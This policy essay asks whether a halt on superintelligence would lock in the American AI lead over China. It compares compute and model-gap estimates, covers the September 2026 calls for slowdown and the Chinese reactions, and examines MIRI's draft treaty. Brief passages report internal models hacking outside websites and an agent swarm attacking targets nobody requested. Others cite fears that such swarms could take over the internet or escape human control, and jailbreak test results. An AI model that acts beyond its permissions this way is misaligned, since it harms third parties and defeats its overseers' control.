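# Whether a halt on superintelligence would lock in the American lead and keep China out

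## The objection and the size of the American lead

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several AI companies have said they want to build it. A halt on superintelligence is an international agreement to stop the AI development that leads toward ASI until researchers know how to build it safely. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including AI researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition of this kind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns that AI could cause human extinction, has drafted a possible agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on training, research and chips under a coalition led by the United States and China.

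They want a halt because they expect a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human survival, to endanger everyone, whoever builds it. For the same reason, one country cannot carry out a halt alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years, until the next-closest developer caught up. They expect nearly all other states to follow if both countries join, because the two have the most advanced AI and the means to reward or pressure reluctant states. A halt therefore needs the consent of China, which is behind the United States in AI.

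### The objection as an argument

People who doubt that China would ever consent can put their case in four lines:

1. China is behind the United States in AI.
2. A halt would preserve that gap, which China could otherwise close.
3. A state that trails will not accept second place for good.
4. So China will stay out of a halt.

China is behind the United States, and most of this section measures by how much. The claim that a halt would preserve the gap is also factual, but it is harder to check because it depends on what the treaty lets each party keep doing and on a forecast of what would happen without one. The claim that China would refuse second place concerns its motives, which chip counts can't establish. It also assumes that China expects to do better without a halt. If China expects to fall further behind, or fears superintelligence whoever builds it, it gains little by staying out.

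The effect in the second line is usually called lock-in: an agreement preserves a lead that the trailing state might otherwise have closed. American critics can make nearly the opposite complaint about the same proposal. Scher and colleagues themselves list among its drawbacks that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The lock-in complaint is about the ranking on the day of signature, when the United States is first, while the American complaint is about the lead the United States would have gained by carrying on. Both can be partly right, but they conflict. If the gap would have widened without a treaty, a halt hurts the leader and helps the trailing state, and the reverse is true if the gap would have narrowed.

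### Freeze in place, common ceiling and grandfathering

A freeze in place holds each party at its current level. A common ceiling sets one limit for all parties, so those below it can still advance until they reach it. Grandfathering lets parties keep and use models or chips that new rules would no longer allow them to make.

Suppose the leader trained its best model with 100 units of computation and the trailing state trained its best with 40.

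| Rule | Leader's best model | Trailing state's best model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze in place | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Common ceiling of 100 | 100 | up to 100 | down to 0 |
| Common ceiling of 20, both retire older models | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Common ceiling of 20, with grandfathering | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The objection is strongest against a freeze in place and has little force, as far as models go, against a ceiling at the leader's own level. The bottom row is a harder case because its terms treat both parties alike but have the effect of a freeze. It is also a likely outcome, because people who fear advanced AI will want a low ceiling, while companies and their customers will want to keep the products they have. MIRI's draft combines the two by leaving existing models in use and limiting new training to below the size of several of them.

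Such a gap might close over time as training methods improve. A model of 20 units built five years from now could beat a model of 100 units built today. But Scher and colleagues point out that the same improvement would let everyone gradually approach superintelligence while staying under the ceiling, so they would restrict the research behind it. That restriction would also remove the trailing state's slow way to catch up.

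A common ceiling would not remove the leader's advantage in chips. If the leader has nine data centers and the trailing state has one, the trailing state can build an equally good model under the ceiling, but the leader can still run nine copies for every one its rival runs. Only a rule about the chips themselves would change that ratio, and a rule that banned new chips but exempted existing ones would fix it in place.

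### Installed compute

Compute is the stock of chips, data centers and power that companies use to train and run AI. The newest count of who has it is in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports from the research institute Epoch AI. In October 2026 the institute used customs records to work out where AI chips end up. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips that China makes itself, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Citing the same release, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) writes in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, and that China holds about 18 percent of AI chips by number, nearly twice its share by computing power.

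Other ratios range from three to eleven, mostly because they count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives an older split of 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, or five to one, but it covers only the supercomputers in its dataset as of spring 2025. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, projected 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025. That is about three to one, but it counts chips, and many of China's are weak. Parrack (2026) uses nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an October analysis from the research group Forethought. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) takes its figure of eleven to one from another study, and that figure assumes Washington tightens its export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and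 chipmaking tools abroad.

To compare chips of different quality, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, a measure of arithmetic speed relative to the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The conversion suits training but understates how useful chips such as the H20 are for inference, the running of a finished model. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of the H200, a top chip of the same period. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese buyers took nearly 1.5 million H20s, or about 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 also has unusually fast memory, which arguably makes it better than an H100 for inference.

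Smuggling is the largest known uncertainty in the size of the American lead. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and press investigations of the Chinese gray market to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's, which implies about 2 million H100-equivalents in China and 22 million worldwide. If the United States held three quarters of the world total at that date, as Epoch estimated earlier, its lead was about eight to one. The lead would be large at either end of the smuggling range, at roughly ten to one with the low figure and six to one with the high figure.

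Chinese companies also use compute located outside China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access makes up a quarter of China's total, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). This may explain why ChinaTalk, which includes rented Western capacity, reaches 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting supply and 2.8 million by estimating demand. Subtracting a quarter leaves about 2 million. The distinction matters for a treaty because a rule that assigned chips to the country where they are located would leave China with less compute than its companies now use.

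National totals can also mislead about what a single lab can do. CSIS argued that China does not need parity as long as one lab has enough chips in one place to match the largest American training runs, which took about 100,000 chips at the time. That number has since risen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, which Epoch puts at 7 percent of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Spending differs widely too. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

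### Chip production

Many of the chips China has bought came from American designers, and the gap is widest in what China could make by itself. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia this year. With only Chinese memory chips, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Similar percentages appear in many places, but they don't all compare the same things. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wrote in May 2026 that Huawei would reach 4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It credited an analysis of the two companies' product plans, most likely McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. Bresnick's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) gives a lower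 figure. It estimates that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, which would amount to less than 1 percent of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. That comparison includes American companies besides Nvidia, which explains some of the difference but perhaps not all of it.

American chip designers other than Nvidia now supply a lot of computing power. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. That is about as much computing power as all of China held at the end of 2025.

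Huawei looks stronger in sales figures from within China. *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a note from the investment firm AdValorem, cites data from the market researcher IDC, reported by Reuters, showing that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up 86 percent from a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments there fell 44 percent to 678,000. These figures count chips rather than computing power, and they exclude Nvidia's sales outside China. Huawei can therefore come close to replacing Nvidia in the Chinese market by number of chips shipped while its share of the world's computing power stays tiny.

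In the short run, Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. Export controls limit Chinese access to foreign supplies, and Chinese factories make too little. Epoch AI expects that shortage to ease toward 2030. China also cannot buy the best machines for lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Over the next few years, American decisions about selling chips to China are likely to affect the compute gap at least as much as Huawei's chip production does.

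### Model capability

The lead in models is much smaller, and estimates of it use units that cannot be converted into one another. The lowest estimate is 2.7 percent, which Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* takes from the 2026 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index. According to the article, the gap was once in double digits, the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up with the best American systems in February 2025, and Anthropic's top model has since moved 2.7 percent ahead of its Chinese counterpart.

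A percentage like this is a difference in score at one moment, so converting it into time requires knowing how fast scores rise. A 2.7 percent difference is less than three months of progress if the best score rises by 1 percent a month, but nine months if it rises by 0.3 percent. Scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy for the best models, so a small difference in score may hide a large difference in ability.

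MIRI's figure of around six months is an estimate of how long China would need to reach the American level if the United States stopped. Most other estimates in months measure the lag while both countries keep advancing, meaning how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. The two would be equal if Chinese labs progressed at a steady pace whatever the Americans did, but a halt might slow them. Chinese labs learn partly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and an American halt would leave them no newer model to learn from. Closing the last part of the gap could then take longer than the lag suggests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a range of four to eight months, centered on MIRI's figure.

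Estimates from autumn 2026 are somewhat higher. On November 12, the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American labs' lead at six to nine months. On November 27, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months.

| Estimate | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 percent | Stanford AI Index 2026, in the Washington Examiner | Difference in score between the best American and the best Chinese model |
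| Around six months | Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Catch-up time after a lone American pause |
| Four to eight months | AI Futures Project | Lag, as a range |
| At least several months | Anthropic, May 2026 | American lead in model intelligence |
| Six to nine months | Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | Lead of the American frontier labs |
| Up to nine months | Ahmed, November 2026 | Lag that Chinese models may fall to |

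The estimates in this table come from different people using different methods, so they don't show that the gap has grown from six months to nine. A single release can also shift them. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Cain (2026), in *China has subverted the AI race*, says evaluators placed third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems. Such rankings and scores cover only models that companies have released. If American labs hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese labs do, the true gap is larger than public tests show. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "several months".

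### Why a wide chip gap goes with a narrow model gap

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) offers an explanation for how a country with a seventh of its rival's compute can stay within a year of it in models. It argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any one training run, because a single run uses only a small part of a nation's chips.

DeepSeek-R1, the model with which China drew level in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). An H100 chip in practice performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so 10,000 of them would need about twelve days. A run 25 times as large, at 10^26 FLOP, would occupy 100,000 chips, a twentieth of China's stock at the end of 2025, for a month. China has enough chips for one such run, but it has more trouble supplying many at once, along with the failed experiments that precede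 a successful run and the customers who want to use the resulting model.

Research speed also rises more slowly than compute, roughly as its square root. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, well below the national ratio, and that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because labs can run experiments in parallel only up to a point.

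Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones through talent, smuggled and rented chips, and large-scale distillation using fraudulent accounts. It competes with these labs and wants tighter controls, so it has reasons to stress the illicit methods. Independent estimates of smuggling and remote access support its claim about chips, but how much Chinese labs owe to distillation is harder to establish from outside.

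If a halt capped all countries' models at today's American level, China would need perhaps six months to a year to catch up, so the halt would lock in the American lead in models only briefly. Because the cap would not give China more chips, the lasting inequality would be in compute, and therefore in how much AI each country could run.

### Deployment in the economy

How much that inequality matters depends on deployment, the use of AI in businesses, government and the armed forces. Parrack makes the American case by treating compute as a workforce. If China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research, China has 0.5 units left for running AI and the United States has 8.5, seventeen times as much. Parrack uses this argument to reassure Americans that they can safely accept pacing, which means slowing frontier development by agreement or policy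 without stopping it. A Chinese official could see the same calculation as a reason to refuse pacing.

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Revenue is an imperfect measure of use, though, because Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models for free, and a factory that runs one on its own machines adds nothing to their revenue.

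Measures of use in industry favor China, or at least do not favor the United States. The commentary that ChinaTechNews carried in December 2026 lists American businesses' slower adoption of AI than their Chinese counterparts as a weakness. According to the Washington Examiner, the Stanford report puts China ahead in installations of industrial robots. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) describes an American survey with favorable results for Chinese AI in the physical world. This evidence is thinner than the evidence on chips, and robots are only loosely related to the language models that a halt would restrict. Still, Anthropic warns that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster, which it could still do under a halt that did not restrict deployment.

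### Whether China is catching up

The objection also holds only if China is on course to close the gap without a treaty. In chips, the gap has recently widened. The American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 was above its average since 2022, and Huawei's output may shrink relative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power chipmakers sell grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, about 60 percent of all installed compute is less than a year old, so changes in a country's share of new compute quickly change its share of the total.

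Whether the American lead in models grows or shrinks depends on policy. Anthropic argues that if Washington closed off smuggling, overseas data centers and distillation, it might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Washington has begun to do part of this. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department started requiring licenses for shipments of top chips to overseas facilities that serve large Chinese customers. If the Chinese government believed such forecasts, it would have some reason to prefer a halt now, when it is six to nine months behind, to a race that might leave it two years behind.

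China may well not believe the estimates of the American lead, since most come from American institutes and companies. Its stated aim, as Bresnick describes it, is to lead the world in AI by 2030. CSIS tried to reason as a Chinese planner would and found several reasons for patience. China came to dominate electric cars without mastering the combustion engine. Huawei reportedly has a prototype of its own extreme ultraviolet machine and hopes to manufacture in volume with it by 2027. Algorithms that need far less compute would make the American stock of chips less valuable. A planner who counted on any of these would expect the gap to close late in the decade, and would see a halt signed in 2026 as coming just before China's investment produced results.

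## The calls to slow down in September 2026 and China's response

In September 2026, the heads of three leading American AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced models, and Chinese officials and commentators responded within days. This is the closest thing so far to a test of how China would receive a halt. But the proposal fell well short of a halt and came with demands for tighter chip export controls, so the response is indirect evidence about a treaty that would bind both countries equally.

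The calls followed an uneasy summer. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites. Both companies paused training, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed it. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies also signed an open letter asking the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

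On September 12, a few days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day. So did Elon Musk, who owns xAI and sells Anthropic a lot of data center capacity (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

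### What Amodei proposed

*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) describes Altman, Musk and Amodei as calling for a global slowdown. Amodei's own proposal is more limited. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

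Amodei gives two reasons for the change of mind. The first is that AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI, a cycle known as recursive self-improvement, which could move too fast for people to control the results. The second is the July incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He thinks an extra year or two before models become that dangerous would greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

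The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition between companies makes that legally difficult.
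3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

Amodei's plan involves China only at the third step, though he adds that the steps need not happen strictly in order. He also writes that pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Chinese critics who suspected that the plan would protect the American lead could quote this passage as support.

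Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in China's state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Amodei also used the essay to urge Washington to strengthen export controls on China and crack down on distillation by Chinese labs. After the essay, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's policy chief, issued a list of tasks for the government. Berkowitz quotes the first as "blocking the sale of the most advanced chips to adversarial nations like China". Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, reports that he also told the network he has "a hawkish position on China".

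The plan includes chip export controls because China would catch up if only the democracies slowed down. The controls can slow China without its consent, so Americans can start slowing down before any treaty exists. They also make it hard for Beijing to distinguish the plan from an attempt to hold China back.

### Anthropic's argument for a lead

Anthropic had explained the thinking behind this combination in May, when it set out two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls, disrupts distillation and speeds up the use of AI in democracies, which then set the rules for the technology. In the second, Washington does none of this and Chinese labs catch up or pull ahead.

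Anthropic argues that a large American lead is good for safety as well as for American power. When two countries are close, their labs feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and their governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A comfortable lead would ease both pressures. Anthropic also thinks AI safety talks with China will go best if the United States has the influence that comes with a large lead. It considers Chinese labs less careful. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In American government tests that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

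The lock-in raised as an objection to a halt is a goal of American policy in this argument. The argument's weak point is its claim about influence, because a lead large enough to bring China into talks might also convince Chinese leaders that the talks exist to keep them behind. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If China responded by spending more on chips and trusting American proposals less, the lead would make an agreement harder to reach.

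Some Americans suspected a commercial motive too. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". This is the lock-in objection applied to companies, with Anthropic in the lead and the makers of free, open models shut out.

### The Global Times article

Qi published the best-known Chinese version of the objection on September 16, quoting three commentators. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications specialist, argued that the rapid improvement of Chinese models had made American companies nervous. Ma said a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will "want everyone else to slow down". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, a researcher at another Chinese trade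 institute, blamed an American habit of zero-sum thinking and called for coordination among the major economies.

Ma makes two separate complaints. The first is that a halt would lock in the American lead. The second is about cheating. Ma predicts that nobody in America will slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." A treaty could address lock-in with a common ceiling and cheating with inspections, but neither measure would solve the other problem.

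Anthropic's conduct since then is a partial test of the prediction. On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described voluntary steps by the company. Parekh (2026) lists two of them in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*: a wait of 14 days before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. So one company did slow down a little, but the wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, and six weeks is at most a quarter of an American lead of six to nine months. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently didn't think it had given up much.

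A newspaper quoting three commentators is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do. The Global Times is state-run, which suggests that the authorities are comfortable with the argument, but that doesn't make it policy. All three commentators specialize in trade or telecommunications, and none speaks for the officials who would negotiate. Xi Jinping was also about to visit the United States, so China had good reason to complain loudly about export controls beforehand. Anthropic suspects Chinese state media of a similar motive when they call those controls futile.

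Qi also presents Americans who want a slowdown and those who reject one as sharing the aim of containing China. If every American position counts as containment, readers can't learn from the article which one China would prefer.

### Chinese officials and Chinese conditions

The government's own response was milder. On September 14 Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, answered a question about the slowdown by warning that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, and he called for open and inclusive development. In Qi's account, Guo neither accepted nor rejected slower development and did not mention an American lead.

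Around the start of September, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers read as China's conditions for AI talks planned for that month. According to the Center for American Progress, CCTV asked the two countries to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". It also said the United States must first prove that any rules would be "equally effective against its own companies", and suggested investigations and third-party audits of firms such as Anthropic. China was apparently also willing to discuss joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

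These conditions allow limits on dangerous AI that bind both countries and are not disguised commercial restrictions. A halt on superintelligence might meet them, but a plan that combined voluntary American restraint with compulsory chip controls on China would not. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States already largely meets the demand for equal treatment, because it has restricted the release of several American models while exempting Chinese open ones. But Washington has kept its rules for American models secret, so Beijing can't use them to verify equal treatment.

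Private conversations also point to a historical reason for suspicion. In May 2026 Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs the AI Policy Network, described a visit to Beijing in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. He had told a Chinese counterpart that the United States and the Soviet Union needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build toward nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

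The person who replied linked coordination with the stronger power to the weaker power's defeat, without claiming that arms control destroyed the Soviet Union. Someone who made that link would be wary of an American treaty even if its terms were fair. But this is one remark from one unnamed person, retold by an American who wanted to show that Trump had the stronger bargaining position. Beall's other contacts, who included Communist Party advisers and the directors of AI labs, complained about export controls, limits on remote access to chips and the blacklisting of Chinese companies, always in that order. Then they asked to move the conversation from competition to managed risk. Beall takes this as proof that American pressure works, but one would also expect it from people who worry about AI and resent the controls.

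On September 13 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post that spread widely in China. In a passage translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu imagines a future where a few technology companies control most resources and everyone else has only weak AI. Liu doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best models, and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control them. Liu also dislikes the race, but stays in it because other companies would build the same models anyway. A halt that bound those companies would remove that reason for racing. But if Anthropic kept its models and China could not build equal ones, Liu would still have reason to fear that one company would permanently own the best AI.

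Not every Chinese account treats such proposals as a trick. Anthropic had earlier proposed that leading labs slow or pause training together, and a center at Fudan University in Shanghai described that proposal as a response to risk and said it came with strict limitations. Outside China, *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) assumes from the start that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently second.

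### Chinese concern about loss of control

More authoritative Chinese statements show a growing fear of AI itself. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

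The essay weakens the claim that China would never accept second place. If Party leaders think superintelligence could kill everyone, they have to weigh second place under a halt against the danger of no halt. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Party worries less about Chinese labs, which it believes it can control, than about an American lab rushing out a dangerous model under pressure from investors. If so, an agreement that restrained American labs would benefit China even if the United States stayed ahead. But a warning in a Party journal does not commit the government to any particular remedy.

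Trump and Xi have agreed on general principles at their meetings. After the September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Xi had used the same phrase earlier in the year at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded.

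The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks mentioned this. The public accounts of both summits mention a channel, a dialogue and a principle, but no limit on how fast either country may develop AI. That fits the distinction CCTV drew in September between security and competition. China will discuss loss of control as a security problem, but it hasn't said whether slower development is a matter of security or competition.

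### The American claim that a pause would favor China

Many Americans believe that China would gain from a slowdown. On September 8, four days before Amodei's essay, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A week later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its competitive edge over China. Leavy (2026) took the same view in an article headlined *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Bessent and Johnson are mainly objecting to the United States stopping alone, and Amodei would agree with them about that. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause needs several leading labs in several countries.

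Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, arguing against even a treaty that China signs. In the paper, written for the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, they say China favors AI arms control for two reasons. First, the Party intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will hold American companies to the treaty while no Chinese court will do the same to Chinese companies. Second, China is behind, so it benefits from delay: "Slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up, is its net advantage."

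That sentence is almost exactly Ma's complaint with the countries exchanged. It also conflicts with Bessent's statement. If China wants arms control, it is wrong to say that the Chinese won't pause, unless they would sign an agreement and then carry on in secret. Dodge and Hochberg think they would, citing Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, Soviet violations of nuclear agreements, and China's record on trade. They also consider AI impossible to inspect, because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. (They acknowledge that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section of the paper that makes this point.) They would rely instead on denying China chips, which doesn't require China to sign anything.

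Their evidence that China wants arms control is thin. They cite China's 2025 action plan on global governance and its proposal for the World AI Cooperation Organization, but they describe these as calls for cooperation, shared technology and common frameworks. China could want all of those without wanting a limit on its own best models.

### Whether both sides can be right

Specifying who slows down resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose the United States leads China by six months of progress at today's speed, and both countries would keep advancing at that speed without a slowdown. The table shows progress over one year, measured in months of progress at today's speed.

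| What happens | Leader's progress | Trailing state's progress | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows down | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Both slow to half speed | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the leader slows to half speed | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Only the trailing state slows to half speed | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Leader slows to half speed, chip controls cut the trailing state to a quarter | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Bessent, Johnson, and Dodge and Hochberg fear a slowdown by the leader alone, while Ma fears one by the trailing state alone. They can all be right, because these are different outcomes, and inspections that both countries trusted would make both less likely. The last row shows how a suspicious Chinese official might read Amodei's package, as one in which the American companies do slow down but China still falls further behind.

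If both countries slow down equally and honestly, the gap in ability after a year is the same as it would have been without an agreement. At half speed, however, the trailing state needs twelve months instead of six to reach the leader's present level.

This result assumes that both sides would otherwise have moved at the same speed, but Chinese and American expectations differ on that. If Chinese labs would have made 15 months' worth of progress in the year while American labs made 12, the gap would have shrunk to three months, and an agreement that keeps it at six leaves China worse off. If American labs would have made 18 months' worth and Chinese labs 12, the gap would have grown to 12 months, and the same agreement leaves China better off. Ma and the other commentators in the Global Times assume the first trend. Anthropic assumes something like the second, because it expects a lead in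 chips to produce better algorithms, and better models to help build their successors. On that view, a waiting period before AI may be used to improve AI would slow the United States, which benefits most from this cycle. Amodei's plan might then preserve the American lead while preventing it from growing.

If Chinese planners believe they are catching up and American planners believe they are pulling away, each side will expect to lose ground to the other under a slowdown that both honor. They can't both be right, but both may refuse terms that would have helped one of them.

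## MIRI's draft agreement: what it levels and what it leaves unequal

MIRI's draft agreement has fifteen articles with commentary, enough detail to check rule by rule whether a halt would lock in the American lead. Unlike public appeals for a ban, such as the statement of October 2025, it sets numerical limits, though Scher and colleagues call its numbers best guesses that negotiators would revise. Nearly every rule is worded the same for the United States and China, but the same rule can affect countries differently if they start from different positions.

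| Rule | Probable effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| No new training above 10^24 FLOP | Removes most of it for new models |
| American and Chinese inspectors must both approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Narrows it, by showing China new American methods |
| Existing models stay in use | Keeps it |
| No research that advances AI capabilities | Keeps it, by closing the slow way to catch up |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored sites | Keeps the ratio of chips |
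| Chip sales between parties normally allowed, sales of chipmaking tools only by consensus | Depends on American export policy |
| A council of the United States and China, each with a veto | Gives equal power, which tends to preserve the gap |

### Limits on new training

The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that limit to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took about five times the limit, so neither country could train models like these again.

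The draft's limit on training is so low that extra chips would hardly help. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s would reach it in a little over a day and 100,000 in under three hours. China had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s at the end of 2025. Both countries could therefore easily train new models up to the same limit, and any remaining gap between those models would come from differences in data and methods.

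Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. Developers must disclose their code and data in advance. They may use only techniques on a list that the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical staff, maintains. Smaller runs need no approval. (A run of 10^22 FLOP would take 16 H100s about a week.)

These inspections would give China a view of American methods that it lacks today. Chinese inspectors would have to examine the code of any new American run of this size to confirm that it used only approved techniques. The technical body must also pass all the information it receives to both governments. Inspectors are not allowed to take data out of the building, but they could remember what they had read. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.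 Those leaks would partly compensate China for losing newer American models to distill. An American company could avoid such leaks by starting no new runs and relying on the models it already had.

### Existing models

The draft leaves existing models in use, so companies could keep running services such as ChatGPT. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit in mid-2025. Owners would not have to share these models; under the article on testing, a country gets access to a model it did not train only if the owner agrees. Americans could therefore use their own closed models and the many Chinese models that anyone can download, while China would need the owners' permission to use closed American ones.

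Recent figures from Anthropic give an idea of how far existing American models exceed MIRI's limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is less than 100 times the limit.

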